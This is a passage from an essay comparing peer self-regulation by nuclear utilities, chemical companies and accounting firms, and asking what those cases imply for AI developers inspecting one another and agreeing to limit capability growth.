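INPO doesn't publish the ratings, partly so that plant workers will speak frankly. But chief executives see each other's ratings, and their peers' opinion matters most to them. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's yearly conference where they see "a forced ranking of best to worst performers".

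A bad rating also costs a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires all reactor owners to help pay for a serious accident at any reactor, and each can now owe more than $150 million per reactor. The utilities also expected that a second accident like Three Mile Island might end nuclear power in the United States. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book about INPO, takes its title from this predicament.

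The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs INPO with its power to close plants. King and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO sometimes needed the NRC's help. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner hadn't fixed the problems. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing report on the company's management, and the president and chief executive left within months.

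Safety improved a great deal. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 but only about one a year in the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Rees credits INPO with much of the change. But every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Both organizations also missed years of damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining.

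The utilities also had little reason to fear one another, because most were regulated monopolies with their own territories. An Ohio utility couldn't use what its inspector learned at a Georgia plant to take that plant's customers. That changed around 2000, when utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed to sell power. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety at those reactors did not get worse and that some measures improved. So competition doesn't have to ruin peer policing, but nuclear power is a favorable case because a plant that avoids breakdowns also sells more electricity.

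### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

Chemical companies had a similar reputation problem. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable view of it fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

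The program had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Members had to work toward "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but chose their own targets. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the grades. The association could expel a company, but at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes. It relied on meetings where executives from leading companies could embarrass or advise those from lagging ones, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

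King and Lenox could test the program because a federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Some of the 246 chemicals they counted are far more dangerous than others, so they weighted each one by the size of spill that a company must report to the government:

toxicity score = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable spill in pounds)

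A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold adds 1 to the score, while a pound of isopropyl alcohol, with a threshold of 5,000 pounds, adds 0.0002. King and Lenox then estimated how much a factory of a given size and industry would normally emit, and measured how far each factory was above or below that amount.

Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same business, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better image. They then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked instead at changes within each company as it joined or left. Neither test showed any benefit from membership, though the second had little data because few companies joined or left.

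The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen pollution falling and might have credited Responsible Care. King and Lenox suspect that some companies used membership as a "smoke screen" to look as responsible as the rest.

Later research complicates this verdict. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants raised their toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. But in a companion study, they found that the program reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that neighbors and reporters notice an explosion at once, and it can hurt every company in the industry, while few people notice a factory that emits slightly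 too much.

The association responded to criticism by bringing in outsiders. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes with "a modernized management system", as an industry representative put it in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and a security program that third parties would verify. It later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. King's research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program, according to a federal report cited in his *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business). Certification meant that companies no longer graded only themselves, but it still doesn't limit how much they may emit. An auditor certifies that a company has a system for setting and pursuing goals, so a company with modest goals can pass.

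### Accounting firms that reviewed each other

Accounting is the closest precedent for rivals inspecting rivals. After a series of scandals in the 1970s, the profession's main association began requiring firms that audited public companies to have another firm review their work every three years. The reviewers interviewed staff, read a sample of audit files and published an opinion on the firm's quality controls. Each firm could choose its own reviewer, though two firms could not review each other. The Public Oversight Board, a private body funded by the firms' dues, supervised the system.

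*The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) examined 1,001 of these reviews from 1997 to 2003. Only 41 firms, about 4%, received one of the two failing grades. But reviewers disclosed weaknesses at 507 of the firms that passed, and clients took notice of these disclosures.

| Opinion | Number of firms | Average change in public-company clients over the next year |
|---|---|---|
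| Passed with no weaknesses | 453 | +3.5% |
| Passed with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% |
| Failed | 41 | −6.8% |

Clients reacted only after the opinions came out, and mainly to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves. The opinions also matched other evidence, since firms whose clients had been in trouble with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were less likely to get a clean opinion.

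Reviewers were harsher when they competed with the firm under review, either because both were national firms or because they had offices near each other. This is some of the best evidence that rivals make strict inspectors. A competitor could have invented faults to steal clients, but Hilary and Lennox read the reviewed firms' written responses and found none that disputed the review.

However, firms could avoid strict reviewers. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a bad opinion. The largest firms also seem to have been lenient with one another in public. A draft report by SEC staff found that they often gave each other high marks despite discovering major flaws in each other's audits, according to *CFO*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. There were exceptions. For example, Ernst & Young gave a failing grade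 to McGladrey & Pullen, another national firm, in the 2001–2002 round.

In the same round, Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Deloitte praised Andersen after Enron had already failed, though people often recall the praise as coming just before.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 31, 2001 | End of the year that Deloitte's review covered |
| November 8, 2001 | Enron announces that it will correct more than four years of accounts |
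| December 2, 2001 | Enron files for bankruptcy |
| December 2001 | Deloitte completes its review and passes Andersen |
| Early January 2002 | Andersen announces the result, then admits that its staff destroyed Enron documents |
| July 30, 2002 | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act creates a public body to inspect auditors |
| August 31, 2002 | Andersen stops auditing public companies |

Deloitte knew about Enron's false accounts before it finished its review of Andersen. CNN Money (2002) gave August 31, 2001, as the date of the review, which may be one source of the confusion about the timing. The review covered 240 audits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*, with added checks on Andersen's Houston office and on the kinds of transactions that had gone wrong at Enron. But Deloitte never examined the Enron audits. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual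 Report 2001* (2002) explains that reviewers normally skipped any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, a rule that kept them away from the audits most likely to be bad. Deloitte criticized some of Andersen's paperwork and its communication with clients' audit committees, but passed the firm anyway. The board's own staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the result, so neutral oversight didn't make up for leaving out the Enron audits.

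The board had already learned that it had little power. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of auditor independence rules. The board began checking whether other large firms had the same problem, but in May the profession's own organization refused to pay for the checks. The firms agreed to more limited checks, but a year and a half later they still hadn't handed over the documents the board had requested. In January 2002 the board voted to shut itself down, and it recommended that other firms stop reviewing the largest ones.

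Sarbanes-Oxley made the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) responsible for inspecting public companies' auditors. The PCAOB hires its own inspectors and is funded by fees that accounting firms can't withhold. But Lennox and Pittman found that clients did not respond to the PCAOB's early reports the way they had responded to peer reviews, because the public part of a PCAOB report gives no overall grade and usually leaves out problems with a firm's quality controls.

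A public inspector can weaken too. The SEC under the second Trump administration replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. In 2026 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits it inspected at the four largest firms, down from 20% a year earlier. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 28% to 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that laxer oversight is a more plausible explanation for the drop than such a large improvement at all four firms, but admits that this is speculation. The records that could settle the question are confidential.

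### How AI developers compare

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people with no stake in the industry who can find out what its members are doing. The NRC filled that role for INPO. The three cases also suggest other conditions, which AI developers only partly meet.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | Accounting firms | AI developers |
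|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the rest | Yes, through the law, insurance and public opinion | Yes for accidents, barely for routine pollution | Only partly, since rivals took over Andersen's clients | Partly, but a company that breaks a limit may also win the race |
| Failing an inspection is costly | Higher premiums and embarrassment before peers | Almost no cost before certification | Some lost clients | No agreed penalty |
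| An outsider can step in | The NRC could close a plant | Regulators enforced pollution laws, but not the codes | The SEC could act, but the profession controlled the overseer's budget | Governments have restricted models, without a settled procedure |
| Outsiders can see the results | Shutdowns and accidents | Emissions, because of a federal law | Often only after a client collapses | Released models, but little of what happens inside the company |

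Some problems that hit one AI developer also hit others, as when Anthropic's and then OpenAI's models were restricted in June 2026. A public disaster caused by one company's AI would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. But an industry that mainly fears for its reputation can protect it with advertising and lobbying as well as with better conduct. King and Lenox think this may be part of what went wrong with Responsible Care. A chemical company suffers from its own pollution mainly if people blame it, unlike fishermen, who run out of fish if they overfish.

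Developers could create a stronger common interest by sharing liability, as reactor owners do. If five developers, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to split the cost of any serious accident equally, a $10 billion accident at OpenAI would cost Google $2 billion, which would give Google a good reason to watch OpenAI closely. OpenAI would also pay only $2 billion for its own mistake, so it might become less careful unless the others could charge a riskier company more. The agreement would cover harm, however, and a company can make a huge leap in capability without harming anyone at first.

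The penalties that worked on utilities and accountants would work less well on AI developers. A nuclear utility needs insurance, and an audit firm needs clients who trust its work. A company that left September's White House accord would lose some goodwill but none of its chips, customers or staff. Public reports of a capability jump might only impress customers, but reports of failings such as poor security could still help, because customers have their own reasons to avoid those.

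The government could in principle play the NRC's role in AI, and the restrictions of June 2026 showed that it can act suddenly. But INPO benefited from utilities knowing what the NRC could do and having to deal with it every day. Developers that can't predict when officials will step in have less reason to settle problems among themselves first. The accounting firms also refused to fund checks they disliked, and AI evaluators that depend on money from the companies they evaluate could face the same problem.

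The lack of comparable measurements may be the easiest of these gaps to close. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care wasn't reducing pollution only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions in the same form. A similar law could require every frontier developer to report how its best internal model scores on the same set of capability tests. Without something like it, developers could agree to limit capability growth, slow down a little for other reasons, and credit the agreement without anyone being able to disprove the claim.

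Trade secrets would also make AI developers more reluctant than utilities to lend each other inspectors. A presidential commission raised a similar concern about the oil industry after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It recommended that the industry create a safety institute modeled on INPO, but recognized that oil companies compete more directly than utilities and would worry about revealing proprietary information. In 2011, the companies founded the Center for Offshore Safety inside their main lobbying organization, although the commission had wanted it kept separate.

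Peer policing in these three industries also required less of members than a pacing agreement would. INPO pushed operators to run reactors safely, and safer reactors produced more power. Responsible Care never told a company to make fewer chemicals, and peer reviewers never told an accounting firm to turn away clients because it was growing too fast. AI developers could copy these systems fairly directly to inspect one another's security or their monitoring of AI agents. But a limit on capability growth would require them to hold back the product itself, and to check one another far more often than every two or three years.
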